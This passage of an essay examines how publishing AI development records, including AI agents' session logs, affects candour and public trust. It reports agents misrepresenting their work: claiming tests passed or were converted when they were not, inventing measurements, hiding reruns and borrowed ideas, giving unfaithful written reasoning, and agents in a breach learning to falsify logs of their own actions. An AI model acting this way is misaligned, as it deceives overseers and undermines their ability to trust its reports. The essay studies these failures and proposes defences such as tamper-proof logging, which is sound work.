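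That is a point in favor of publishing records, but influencing what a meeting discusses does not necessarily lead to better decisions, and Hansen and colleagues do not claim that monetary policy improved. The result on dissent is also shaky. It lost statistical significance when they sorted the words into 70 topics instead of 40, and a similar test on dissent that researchers had identified by reading the transcripts found no significant effect. The fall in questions is clearer and perhaps more worrying for an AI company, because asking in a meeting what had happened to the German requests could have exposed the mistake in the fictional company's test.

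### Why an engineer might not log a warning

Prat, one of the study's three economists, had already explained why experts might keep quiet. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) showed that an expert who wants to seem able may ignore what she knows and do what people expect an able expert to do. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who has to log whether a new model looks safe.

Suppose that 80% of releases are safe. A skilled engineer reads the signs correctly 90% of the time, and an unskilled one 50% of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. Half of all engineers are skilled, but nobody knows which half, including the engineers. If they all log what they see, 1,000 releases will produce these warnings:

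| | Skilled engineers (500 releases) | Unskilled engineers (500 releases) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe releases they warn about | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Safe releases they warn about | 40 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| Total warnings | 130 | 250 |

A reader who knows nothing else about an engineer should start out 50% confident that she is skilled. Only 130 of the 380 warnings come from skilled engineers, so that confidence should fall to about 34% if she logs a warning. It should rise to about 60% if she logs "safe". An engineer who cares mainly about her reputation will therefore keep her worry to herself. Once readers realize that every engineer does this, they learn nothing from a log without warnings.

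The company loses useful information. Most of the warnings are false alarms, but 140 of the 380, or 37%, are right, while only 20% of all releases are unsafe. A release that draws a warning is nearly twice as likely to be unsafe as the average release, which could easily justify another week of tests. In Prat's own model the evidence is stronger, and a release that draws a warning is more likely to be unsafe than safe, but the reason to stay silent is the same.

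Prat concluded that employers generally benefit from seeing an expert's results but can lose by also seeing her choices. In his main example, an expert whose employer sees only the results makes the right choice 62.5% of the time. If the employer also sees the choice, the expert always picks whatever makes her look able, and is right only half the time. A company that publishes its engineers' signed notes is disclosing their choices, rather than a result such as the number of harmful answers users reported, and it may get worse notes.

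The engineer in this example can write only "safe" or "unsafe", but a real engineer can give details, such as the 58 time-outs. An unskilled engineer would struggle to invent those, so a detailed warning might well improve the reputation of whoever writes it. Publicity is therefore most likely to suppress hunches, such as the feeling among OpenAI's testers that the GPT-4o update was slightly off. Engineers also care about things besides their reputations. One who is confident of her skill may even exaggerate her disagreements to show it.

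### Delay and anonymity

A company could try to keep its engineers candid by publishing the log only after everyone knows how the release turned out. Prat's argument supports this, because an engineer who hid a good warning would then look foolish. But in the example above, the delay removes only about half of the temptation to hide one. Suppose the signs look bad to the engineer, and readers still assume that engineers log what they see. If she logs "safe" anyway, the release has a 63% chance of going well, which would make readers 64% confident in her skill, and a 37% chance of going badly, which would lower their confidence to 17%. Their confidence would average about 47%, which is less than the 60% she would get if readers never learned the outcome but more than the 34% she can expect from an honest warning.

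The Fed's experience also suggests that delaying publication does not stop people from changing how they speak, since its members did so even though nobody would read the transcripts for five years. They might have changed more if publication had been immediate. But an AI company's log would be of little use to the public after five years, because hardly anyone would still be using the model.

Hansen and colleagues explain that the Bank of England's interest-rate committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting and reads out prepared statements on the second. The Bank publishes transcripts of the second day, after eight years, and none of the first. An AI company could similarly publish the prepared case for a release and keep its working notes private. This would probably encourage better preparation without discouraging questions. But the note about the time-outs was a working note,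 so an outside examiner would need to read it on the public's behalf.

Aviation safety reporting relies on anonymity. In December 1974, an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. They told their company, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited people to report such mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports.

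NASA removes names and other identifying details from aviation safety reports before adding them to a public database. The FAA has promised not to use the reports to punish the people who send them, except in cases of crimes or accidents. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. NASA has received more than two million reports, which suggests that many people trust the arrangement.

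An independent body could collect reports from AI engineers in the same way. It would be harder to hide who wrote them, because only a handful of people may work on a filter, and a manager who had refused an engineer's request for another week of tests would recognize her report. NASA also removes the names of airlines, so readers learn about dangers without learning which airlines to avoid. Removing company names would work well for a fault that many AI companies might share, such as a script that miscounts time-outs. But the public can't use reports that omit a company's name to judge whether that company deserves trust.

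### Lawsuits

Engineers and their employers also have to consider how their notes could be used in court. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. If someone harmed by the fictional model sued, the note of 2 March would help show that the company knew its test was unreliable. A company that knowingly ignores a danger may have to pay punitive damages, so its lawyers might well prefer that engineers raise such worries by telephone rather than in writing.

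This has affected what at least one major AI developer keeps. In August 2024, a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and criticized how far it had gone to avoid creating a paper trail. For years, Google had by default deleted many staff chats after 24 hours, and it had trained employees to avoid terms such as "market share". The case was about competition, but a company worried about lawsuits over an unsafe model would have similar reasons for caution.

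Delaying publication wouldn't help much, because a court can demand a log well before the company plans to release it. Arguing that people need privacy to speak frankly won't always prevent this. In a 1974 ruling that Prat quotes, the US Supreme Court accepted that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances", but still ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes.

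The law also gives companies reasons to keep records. A company that wrote nothing down will find it hard to prove that it took care, and judges can punish one that destroys evidence. So companies will probably record every test they passed and write little about what worried their staff.

Lawmakers could reduce the pressure by protecting some documents. In the United States, people suing over a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's official report as evidence, though they can use the underlying facts. Similar protection for AI incident reports would give companies one less reason to write bland ones. Protecting engineers' notes as well might make them franker, but it could also let a company that ignored a warning keep the proof from the people it harmed. If the law protected only the report, the victims could still use the note of 2 March, so a company worried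 about lawsuits would still prefer that engineers not write such notes.

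## Development logs written by AI agents

When an AI agent does development work, software usually records every step automatically, including steps the company may later regret having on record. A human engineer doing the same work can leave a concern out of her notes if she fears a lawsuit.

AI agents now write much of the record of how AI companies build their systems, because they do much of the development work. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) links the figure to the document Anthropic filed for its stock market listing.

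Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from almost none in February. "Led" means that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while humans supervised. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at the time. On such tasks, an agent may make small choices that no employee thinks about, such as counting a time-out as a refusal. Nobody could write these choices down later from memory, so the agent's log may be the only record.

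### What a session log holds

A session log is the transcript of one stretch of work by an agent. Suppose the fictional company had told an agent to write and run its filter test. The log might contain:

| Part of the log | In the fictional case |
|---|---|
| Instructions | An engineer asks for a test of the filter on 1,000 harmful requests by midnight |
| Written reasoning | The agent notes that some German requests are timing out and that a rerun would take too long |
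| Tool calls (commands the agent sends to other software) | It edits the script to count time-outs as refusals, then runs the test |
| Results | 1,000 responses, 58 of them empty |
| Summary | The agent reports that the filter brings harmful answers down to 12 in 1,000 |

The summary doesn't reveal the faulty line. A reader could find it from the code alone, but would need the log to learn that the agent deliberately ignored the time-outs.

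Real logs often leave out the model's reasoning. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which agents helped people write software, and only about 6,600 included the reasoning.

### Publishing the sessions

Ola Prøis released the code of Ferrite, a text editor that AI had written for him. A commenter on the forum Hacker News compared this to releasing a model's weights without its training data, because nobody could see the prompts behind the code. Prøis came to agree, and in *Beyond Open Source* he proposes "open method", which means publishing the process as well as the code. He has published a description of his workflow, the requirements he wrote for the AI, his task lists and the messages he used to start new sessions. He suggests that other projects add a standard file, AI_METHOD.md, that names the AI tools, outlines the workflow and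 links to example prompts.

Prøis accepts that prompts can reveal trade secrets and that failed attempts can expose security weaknesses, so he would let developers withhold some material. He also described his workflow afterwards, in response to the criticism. In open-notebook science, this is called "selected content". It would help another programmer learn from him, but a company could follow the same advice and leave out every session that went badly.

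Raw sessions are better evidence, and some programmers already publish them. The people in the SWE-chat collection had installed a tool that saves each session and links it to the resulting code. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of the code the agents wrote made it into the finished projects, and that users objected or interrupted in about half of all turns. The rejected code and the objections are much of what a design rationale should contain, and nobody had to write them up separately. A second study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), draws on 20,574 public sessions from 1,639 projects.

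Outsiders can use these sessions to measure how often agents mislead people. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used an AI model to grade sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce, Zhang's own laboratory. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests. The grader found severe overselling of this kind in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. A company running 30,000 sessions a day would get about 540 seriously misleading accounts daily at the SWE-chat rate and 30 at Transluce's.

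The gap between those rates is a good reason not to apply either to an AI company. The people in SWE-chat are volunteers working on public projects who knew strangers could read their sessions. A company would have to publish its own logs, or show them to an examiner, before anyone could work out its rate.

### What agents leave out of their summaries

Few people will read whole sessions. The typical session in an earlier release of SWE-chat had 59 actions. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents completed one such session a day, together they would take nearly 1.8 million actions a day. Most readers will rely on summaries, which agents usually write too.

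*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, May 2026) describes how researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used agents to add two test cases to a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, behaves in fusion reactors. The program follows the nuclear industry's strict documentation rules, so the team saved the full session logs along with AI-written summaries for human readers. They reported that the summaries "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making in notable ways", and they think more specific instructions would help. The observation comes from two cases, and the team gave no count of what was missing, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

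*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the automatic records of their actions in 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omissions are harmless, since readers don't need to know every file an agent opened. But reports left out almost as much when the work was good as when a person later had to correct it, so readers can't treat a sparse report as a sign of trouble.

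Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also looked at what agents reported after abandoning their plans. They sorted every planned, actual and reported step into six types, such as reading, writing and running. Suppose an agent plans to read a script, edit it and run it, but actually reads it, runs it and reads it again. It then reports that it edited and ran the script. Both reported steps appear in the plan in the same order, so the report's match with the plan is 2/2. Only running the script appears among the agent's actions, so the report's match with those is 1/2. The difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a positive difference means that the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

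The median difference across 2,327 sessions was zero, so agents did not generally describe their plans instead of their work. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan. The measure is crude, because a typical report made only four claims. Still, the result is worrying, because people who read a log to find out what went wrong most need accurate reports of the sessions that departed from the plan.

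Some of the claims the researchers checked by hand had no support. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them.

The full log doesn't reveal every fault. At Idaho National Laboratory, an agent that had to read measurements off a published graph made some of them up without expressing any doubt. Nothing in its account would have made a reader of the session suspicious. Someone had to compare the numbers with the graph to find the error, and the team ended up reading the measurements off by hand.

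### Epoch AI's test of agents as researchers

Agents can also mislead people about the results of research. The research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human method, and each got 3,000 hours of chip time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable's method didn't improve performance.

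The agents' write-ups made their work look better than the transcripts did. When the agents got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so the best of several runs overstates how good a method is. If a useless method scores 61 on average, with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 62.5. The transcripts show that both agents understood this. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. Sol didn't mention its reruns. Both also played down how much they had borrowed from existing work.

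Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, so a reader could have confirmed each sentence and still believed the methods worked. Most of the distortion came from what the agents left out, and Epoch could identify it because it had the transcripts.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher on the same task, probably because it had learned about the human method during training. It searched for the method's name in the code it had been given and rebuilt part of the method, but never acknowledged where the idea came from. This evidence comes from a single research task, so how often agents behave this way is unknown. But a company that let agents write its development log without checking the transcripts would be taking a considerable risk.

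### Whether written reasoning is the real reasoning

Epoch's agents wrote down what they were doing, but models don't always mention what influenced them. Researchers showed this by adding hints to questions, first in 2023 and again in 2025 with newer models that reason at length before they answer. If a model changes its answer to match a hint, a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. According to the summary in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), the models tested in 2025 rarely mentioned the hints they had used.

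Those models are now old, and later findings are more complicated. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. A follow-up from August, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), found that faithfulness also depends on where and how a cue reaches the model.

Readers should probably trust written reasoning more when a decision requires planning. METR had good reason to take the agents' reasoning about an attack on Hugging Face seriously, because they could hardly have coordinated it over several days without writing out their plans. But an agent can choose how to count a time-out without planning, so it might give no reason, or give one that had no effect on the choice.

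A model's internal signals may contain information that its written reasoning lacks. In a 2026 experiment, Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, simple programs that read those signals, to predict whether a model would use a hint (*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*). Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted this as well as another AI model that read all of the reasoning, and they did better than that model once the reasoning was finished. An examiner would need access to the model's internals to use a probe.

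Published logs may not contain the full reasoning. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median passage of reasoning was 40 characters long, or about seven words. They think these passages were summaries.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Agents in the Hugging Face breach worked out how to falsify records of their own actions and, according to METR, got their techniques to work in trials. A company therefore needs to capture its logs with a system its agents can't write to.

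Bhave and colleagues went part of the way towards this because their agents overlooked instructions during long sessions. They recommend a hook, a small program that runs whenever someone submits code and adds the session log. This works well against overlooked instructions, but an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to edit the log before the hook copies it, or skip the hook.

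It would be safer to put a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program would copy each command to another machine before running it, and copy each result there before showing it to the agent. The agent would have no login for that machine. The company's staff would have one, so the company could also publish hash commitments to show that nobody had edited the log later. The barrier would have to be strong, because OpenAI's agents broke into some of the company's own systems that summer.

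A log captured this way is good evidence of what an agent did. An examiner can separately test whether the reasons the agent gave were its real ones.

### The removal test

One way to test a stated reason is to remove the evidence that the agent cited and see whether its decision changes. Suppose an agent at the fictional company recommended releasing the model on 10 March, citing the result of 12 harmful answers in 1,000. An examiner could give the same model everything the agent had seen at that point and ask it to decide again 20 times. She could then repeat this without the test result, and again without the deadline. She might get one of these two patterns:

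| What the model receives | Recommends release, if the test result mattered | Recommends release, if the deadline mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Everything except the test result | 4 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Everything except the deadline | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

In the second pattern, the agent cited the test result but would have recommended release even without it. A model can give different answers to the same question, so without the first row the examiner might mistake random variation for an effect.

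An agent's reasons are easier to check than a human's in one respect, because someone can remove a fact from the information the agent was given and have it decide again. The manager who refused the engineer another week can't forget that customers expected the model on 10 March and then reconsider.

Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning*, ran a simple version of the test at Amazon Web Services. Their software ranked an agent's sources, mainly by how closely each one's text matched the agent's answer and reasoning. They removed the top source and, in a separate run, the bottom one, and measured how similar each new answer was to the original, with 1 meaning the same. Across three tasks, the similarity was 0.72 to 0.78 without the top source and 0.89 to 0.93 without the bottom one. In one task, the agent advised an invented mathematics student to become a policy analyst,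 but suggested data science when his social media activity was removed.

The three tasks used made-up data and an old model, and the ranking came from separate software, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents state their own reasons accurately. But the test proved easy to run and needed few resources.

The test can also mislead. If an agent had two good reasons and either was enough, removing one would change nothing, and the examiner might wrongly conclude that it hadn't mattered. She would also have to test removing both at once. Deleting the test result might stop a model from recommending release simply because the result was missing. To avoid this, she could change the figure from 12 to 40 instead.

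She would also need the version of the model that made the decision. OpenAI cut off access to its main model after the Hugging Face breach, so METR couldn't have run the removal test on it. Companies also routinely retire old models. To let outsiders test its agents' reasons, a company would have to keep those models available, along with everything the agents had seen when they decided.

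## Whether published reasoning makes people trust a developer

Most people who read part of a company's development log, or a news story about it, will decide how far to trust the company without rerunning its agents or comparing its summaries with the transcripts. Researchers have studied how people make such judgments, mostly about governments and simple AI tools.

Publishing reasons could make readers trust companies more on average. It could also help them tell careful companies from careless ones, which is a different effect. Suppose an experimenter asks people to rate their trust in two companies from 0 to 100, then shows them each company's log and asks again. She might get either of these results:

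| | Before reading | After reading, if the logs only reassure | After reading, if the logs help people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Careless company | 50 | 60 | 35 |

The reassuring logs raise average trust by ten points, but readers still can't tell the trustworthy companies from the others. The useful logs leave the average at 50 but give readers warranted trust, which depends on whether a company deserves it. Most experiments on transparency have measured only average trust, which would make the reassuring logs look like a success and the useful ones a failure.

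### Reasons and open meetings

The Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and her colleagues compared giving people the reasons for a decision with letting them watch it being made. In one experiment, reported in the draft *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010), upper secondary students read an account of a school meeting about mobile phones in class and formal complaints against teachers. Each student got one of five versions at random and rated how fair the procedure had been.

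| What the students read | How fair they thought it was |
|---|---|
| Closed meeting, no reasons given | Less fair than every other version |
| Closed meeting, reasons given afterwards | Fairer than with no reasons |
| Webcam in the room, reasons given afterwards | About the same as a closed meeting with reasons |
| The same, with an extract in which people bargained and made threats | About the same as a closed meeting with reasons |
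| The same, with an extract in which people debated respectfully | Fairer than either closed meeting, or the webcam without an extract |

In research with students, giving reasons for a decision increased acceptance of it, and a webcam added nothing unless the students also read a respectful debate. *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, a paper on this work, concludes that decision-makers can win considerable acceptance just by carefully justifying a closed-door decision afterwards.

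This is encouraging for a company that wants to publish only its reasons, but less so for its readers. The reasons worked even though the students couldn't check whether they were the real ones. A company would also choose its own extracts, and would presumably pick ones that show a respectful debate. De Fine Licht and Naurin gave no sample sizes in this early account, so it is hard to say how precise the results are.

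Openness can also reduce trust, especially when people's health is at stake. In another experiment in the draft, citizens read about a health authority that had stopped funding in vitro fertilization to spend more on psychiatric care for adolescents. Some articles explained who had decided and how. People who read only about the decision trusted health care institutions the most. De Fine Licht and Naurin suggest that people know budgets are limited but dislike seeing anyone openly weigh health against money, a choice psychologists call a taboo trade-off.

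A later experiment with 1,032 participants tested this idea by comparing two kinds of decision. As Business of Government (2014) summarizes it, people accepted the closure of a library after a fully open process, even if they disagreed with the decision. But they were more willing to protest against a decision to build crosswalks instead of traffic barriers after an equally open process than when officials had only explained their reasons afterwards.

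Releasing a risky AI model is more like the decision about traffic barriers. Suppose the fictional company wrote that retraining would have prevented many harmful answers but cost it $5 million in sales. The public needs to know this, yet the company might lose more trust by disclosing it than a rival would by keeping quiet. That is a good argument for requiring every company to explain such trade-offs.

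In an experiment with 1,099 participants, reported in de Fine Licht's *Transparency actually*, people who thought a decision was transparent also thought it fairer and were more willing to accept it. But their impression of transparency came largely from cues, such as statements by outsiders, and less from how transparent the process had been. Actual transparency had no direct effect on whether they accepted the decision. A headline that calls a company open may therefore improve its reputation more than publishing detailed development logs.

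In *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, de Fine Licht draws together five such experiments and concludes that justifications can work as well as fuller kinds of openness, or better. All five used scenarios about single decisions, so someone who has followed a company for years and remembers which promises it kept might respond differently to its reasons.

### Reviews of government transparency

Surveys often find that people who think their government is open also trust it more. Ripamonti, who reviewed this research for a doctoral thesis, warns that many of these studies measure both by asking the same people. The government's supporters may well say both that it is open and that they trust it.

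In experiments, the effects of transparency on trust tend to be modest. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) combined 436 results from 49 studies and found a positive average effect of 0.13, small by the usual standards. The effect was weaker for transparency about decision-making, which is what a development log mostly offers.

Trust may be the wrong reason to want openness. *25 Years of Transparency Research* (Cucciniello et al., 2017) reviewed 187 publications and found that transparency was better at reducing corruption and improving financial management than at creating trust. If a manager at the fictional company knew she would have to publish her reason for refusing another week of tests, she might allow it, and the public would be safer even if nobody trusted the company more.

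Some supporters hope that people will be reassured just by knowing they could look at the records. *Latent transparency and trust in government* tested this in two American experiments by telling people about their right to request government documents. This did not raise their trust in government agencies and may have lowered it slightly. *Transparency and trust* concluded from three other experiments that transparency is a "hygiene factor", meaning that it doesn't win people over but can put them off if it disappoints them. A company that promises openness and then publishes only a few extracts runs that risk.

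Trends in public opinion can't show whether published reasoning makes people trust a developer either. Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 global survey as evidence that public trust in AI is declining. Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index also fell that year, but AI has changed in so many other ways that nobody can tell from these trends whether secrecy caused the loss of trust.

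### Empty explanations

In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library copying machine to let them go first. When the researchers had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they gave no reason, and 94% agreed if they said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed if they said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. When they had 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than none, perhaps because people think harder about a request that inconveniences them more.

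Researchers call an empty explanation of this kind placebic, after the placebo in a drug trial. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested such explanations in an app that appeared to recommend meals. They asked 30 people to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch.

| | Why the app asked for personal details | Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | Chose the salad |
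|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | No reason | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Empty explanation | The algorithm needed them | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real explanation | The algorithm used them to work out the calories and nutrients she needed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The empty explanation did almost as well as the real one, and apparently led some people to overrule the mother's tastes. But six people given the real explanation strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three given the empty one. All 30 participants had a background in information technology. Each group had only ten people, and the researchers didn't test whether the differences could be due to chance.

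A design rationale can be just as uninformative. If the fictional company had written that it chose a filter "because a filter was the best way to make the model safe", readers would have learned nothing they couldn't have guessed. In its actual rationale, the company admitted that users may get past the filter by rephrasing their requests, which is a claim readers can test.

Later experiments give only partial support to the idea that empty explanations work. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to claim their state pensions. During practice, one group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 would bring a certain person the most money. A third got useful ones, for example that someone who will live a long time should claim late to get larger monthly payments. Everyone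 then took a test without help. On average, answers were wrong by 2.5 years in the group given useful explanations, 3.1 years in the group given empty ones and 2.9 years in the group given none.

People were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were useful or empty, though only the useful ones taught them anything. But those who got empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than those who got none. The study measured satisfaction, not trust, so it doesn't directly repeat the diet app experiment. Still, it suggests that asking people whether they liked an explanation is a poor way to judge its quality.

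In another experiment, *My, my, how can I resist you?* by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people had an AI's prediction to help them guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Bogus explanations seem to have made them less likely to follow the AI. People may see through a bad argument about pop songs because they have strong opinions about them, but few have such opinions about training a filter.

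Trust may also depend on who readers think is giving the explanation. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations raised trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. Companies usually publish development logs under the names of their staff, so readers of a log may be more easily reassured than users of an app.

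Readers can also think they understand a system better than they do. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Shymanski and colleagues, 2026), 128 people looked at charts of how an AI system had made its decisions, with and without a written explanation by a language model. On a five-point scale, the explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. They may have understood more, but in an earlier experiment that the paper cites, people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test on the system.

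### Cards, bad news and admitted doubts

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether a real development log makes people trust its developer. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) comes fairly close. It compared a short card on an AI system's risks and benefits with a longer report, and collected 235 responses from developers, compliance experts and members of the public. People found the card clearer and quicker to understand, though some thought it too simple for complex decisions. These findings are useful for choosing a format, but a clear card doesn't show that the company was careful.

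There is better evidence on how people respond to bad news, although it concerns public authorities. *Bridging the Trust Gap through Proactive Transparency* (Kalaycı, Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a Turkish university during the COVID-19 pandemic. Good news made the authority seem more trustworthy, but it also made the information look biased, which undid some of the benefit. Bad news damaged trust directly but made the information more believable.

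If readers respond to AI companies in the same way, OpenAI's admission that it overruled its testers' doubts about GPT-4o probably made the rest of its account more credible but hurt its reputation. Kalaycı and colleagues found some sign that good news had more influence overall, so a company that cares only about its image still has a reason to publish its successes and leave out its failures.

Admitting uncertainty appears to do less harm to trust. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies found no clear effect. So an engineer who writes that she is only 60% confident probably won't gain or lose readers' trust, even though she gives them more information than she would by sounding certain.

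A researcher could test incident reports cheaply by showing one group OpenAI's short first post on the GPT-4o update and another group its longer second post. The researcher would then ask both groups how much they trusted OpenAI, followed by whether they thought its staff had been warned before the release. The first question would measure reassurance, and the second whether people had learned what they needed to judge the company.

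### O'Neill on judging trustworthiness

These experiments fit Onora O'Neill's argument in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She argued that people who want to place their trust well should worry more about deception than secrecy, and that publishing more information does not prevent deception. It may even encourage evasion. For example, a teacher who knows that a pupil will read a reference may write something too bland to be useful to an employer.

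O'Neill thinks people judge others mainly by asking questions, listening to the answers, and seeing over time whether claims hold up and promises are kept. A published document supports this kind of checking only if readers can trace its claims to evidence or question someone who has to answer. Dated forecasts and short programs that reproduce bugs help readers check claims. A company could also take readers' questions, as BigScience did, even if it keeps its code private.

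Many people seem to want a way to check what they read. When Smith and colleagues asked which features would be most useful in a simple task with a chatbot, 72% of ordinary users put its sources among their top three. One focus group participant wanted sources "so that we can make sure that the information is accurate". These findings are about a chatbot's answers, but people would also want a way to check a company's claim that only 12 in 1,000 answers were harmful.

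In *Transparency and Trust in Government*, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2016) class O'Neill among the pessimists, who think government is too complex to explain easily and expect openness to produce mainly scandals. That seems a little unfair, because O'Neill objects to disclosure that people can't use, and much of what she recommends requires more information of the right kind. The harder problem is that active checking takes time. A voter can't question the staff of every company whose AI might affect her, and a company couldn't answer every voter.

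### Ananny and Crawford on seeing and power

In a 2018 paper, *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford objected more broadly that people can look inside a system and still not understand it, and that understanding it may give them no power over it.

De Fine Licht and Naurin describe a proposal to put cameras in British operating rooms. Surgeons feared that patients would lose faith in them on learning that they often worked to loud rock music. An outsider might think the music careless, even though the surgeons might need it to concentrate for eight hours. Outsiders could misread a logbook in the same way. The many restarts in Meta's logbook look like incompetence to anyone who doesn't know how often large training runs fail.

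Many people do not know what information is available about AI systems. Only 29% of the ordinary users in Smith and colleagues' survey had heard of system cards or used one, compared with 73% of the people who build AI products and 68% of those who work on policy. Of all 400 people surveyed, 121 could not say whether independent audits were available for the AI tool they used. Most of the ordinary users came from a website for paid surveys, so the general public may know even less.

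Published reasoning may also fail to earn trust if people have no power to act on it. Ananny and Crawford warned that people may become cynical if a company reveals bad conduct and nothing happens. The draft by de Fine Licht and Naurin cites research in which people who had a say but little influence reacted worse than people who had no say at all. One user in the focus group asked about AI companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?" A customer who dislikes the fictional company's reasons can cancel her subscription, but the person most at risk from a harmful answer may never have been a customer.

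Ananny and Crawford's argument is a serious objection to relying on disclosure alone. It is more a reason to give someone the authority to act on what the records contain, such as a regulator who can fine the company or an examiner who can publish her findings, than to prefer code to written reasons, since reading code gives people no more power.

### People who read on the public's behalf

The usual reply to O'Neill, and to Ananny and Crawford, is that ordinary people don't have to read the documents, because journalists, rivals and researchers can read them and raise the alarm. This sometimes works very well. In late 2000, the investor Jim Chanos studied the public accounts that Enron's auditor had approved. He noticed that the company earned surprisingly little on its capital and had made puzzling deals with partnerships run by one of its executives. He bet that its shares would fall.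 In March 2001, Bethany McLean of *Fortune* magazine asked in print how Enron made its money. Enron went bankrupt that December.

AI companies already have readers like these. Forlini and Mowshowitz both found gaps in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach without needing OpenAI's code. Someone who read only their articles would have a better idea of how far to trust the report than someone who had only skimmed its 37 pages.

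People who build products on top of AI models can also read the documentation on behalf of everyone else. When Smith and colleagues asked builders to choose between models for a product, 77% ranked at least one item such as documentation, audits or training data among the three most useful features, compared with 56% when the task was asking a chatbot a simple question. If builders refused to buy poorly documented models, their customers would benefit even if they had never heard of a system card. So far, though, thorough documentation doesn't seem to make open-weight models more popular.

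Expert readers have interests of their own. Chanos stood to make money if others lost faith in Enron, and a rival might exaggerate the faults in a company's log. Experts can also judge badly. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists put too much trust in charts meant to explain a model. Because people rely so heavily on outside cues to decide whether an institution is open, a careless reviewer who praises a log could mislead far more people than the log alone would.

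Who controls the material also affects what these readers can find. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite research that found a free press more effective against corruption than rules under which governments release their own information, because officials can tidy up what they release but can't predict what a reporter will discover. Enron prepared its own accounts, but the law required it to publish them and made it a crime to falsify them. If the fictional company published its journal and rationale voluntarily, a good reporter might ask why it hadn't retrained the model, but she probably wouldn't ask about the 58 time-outs unless an engineer told her about them.
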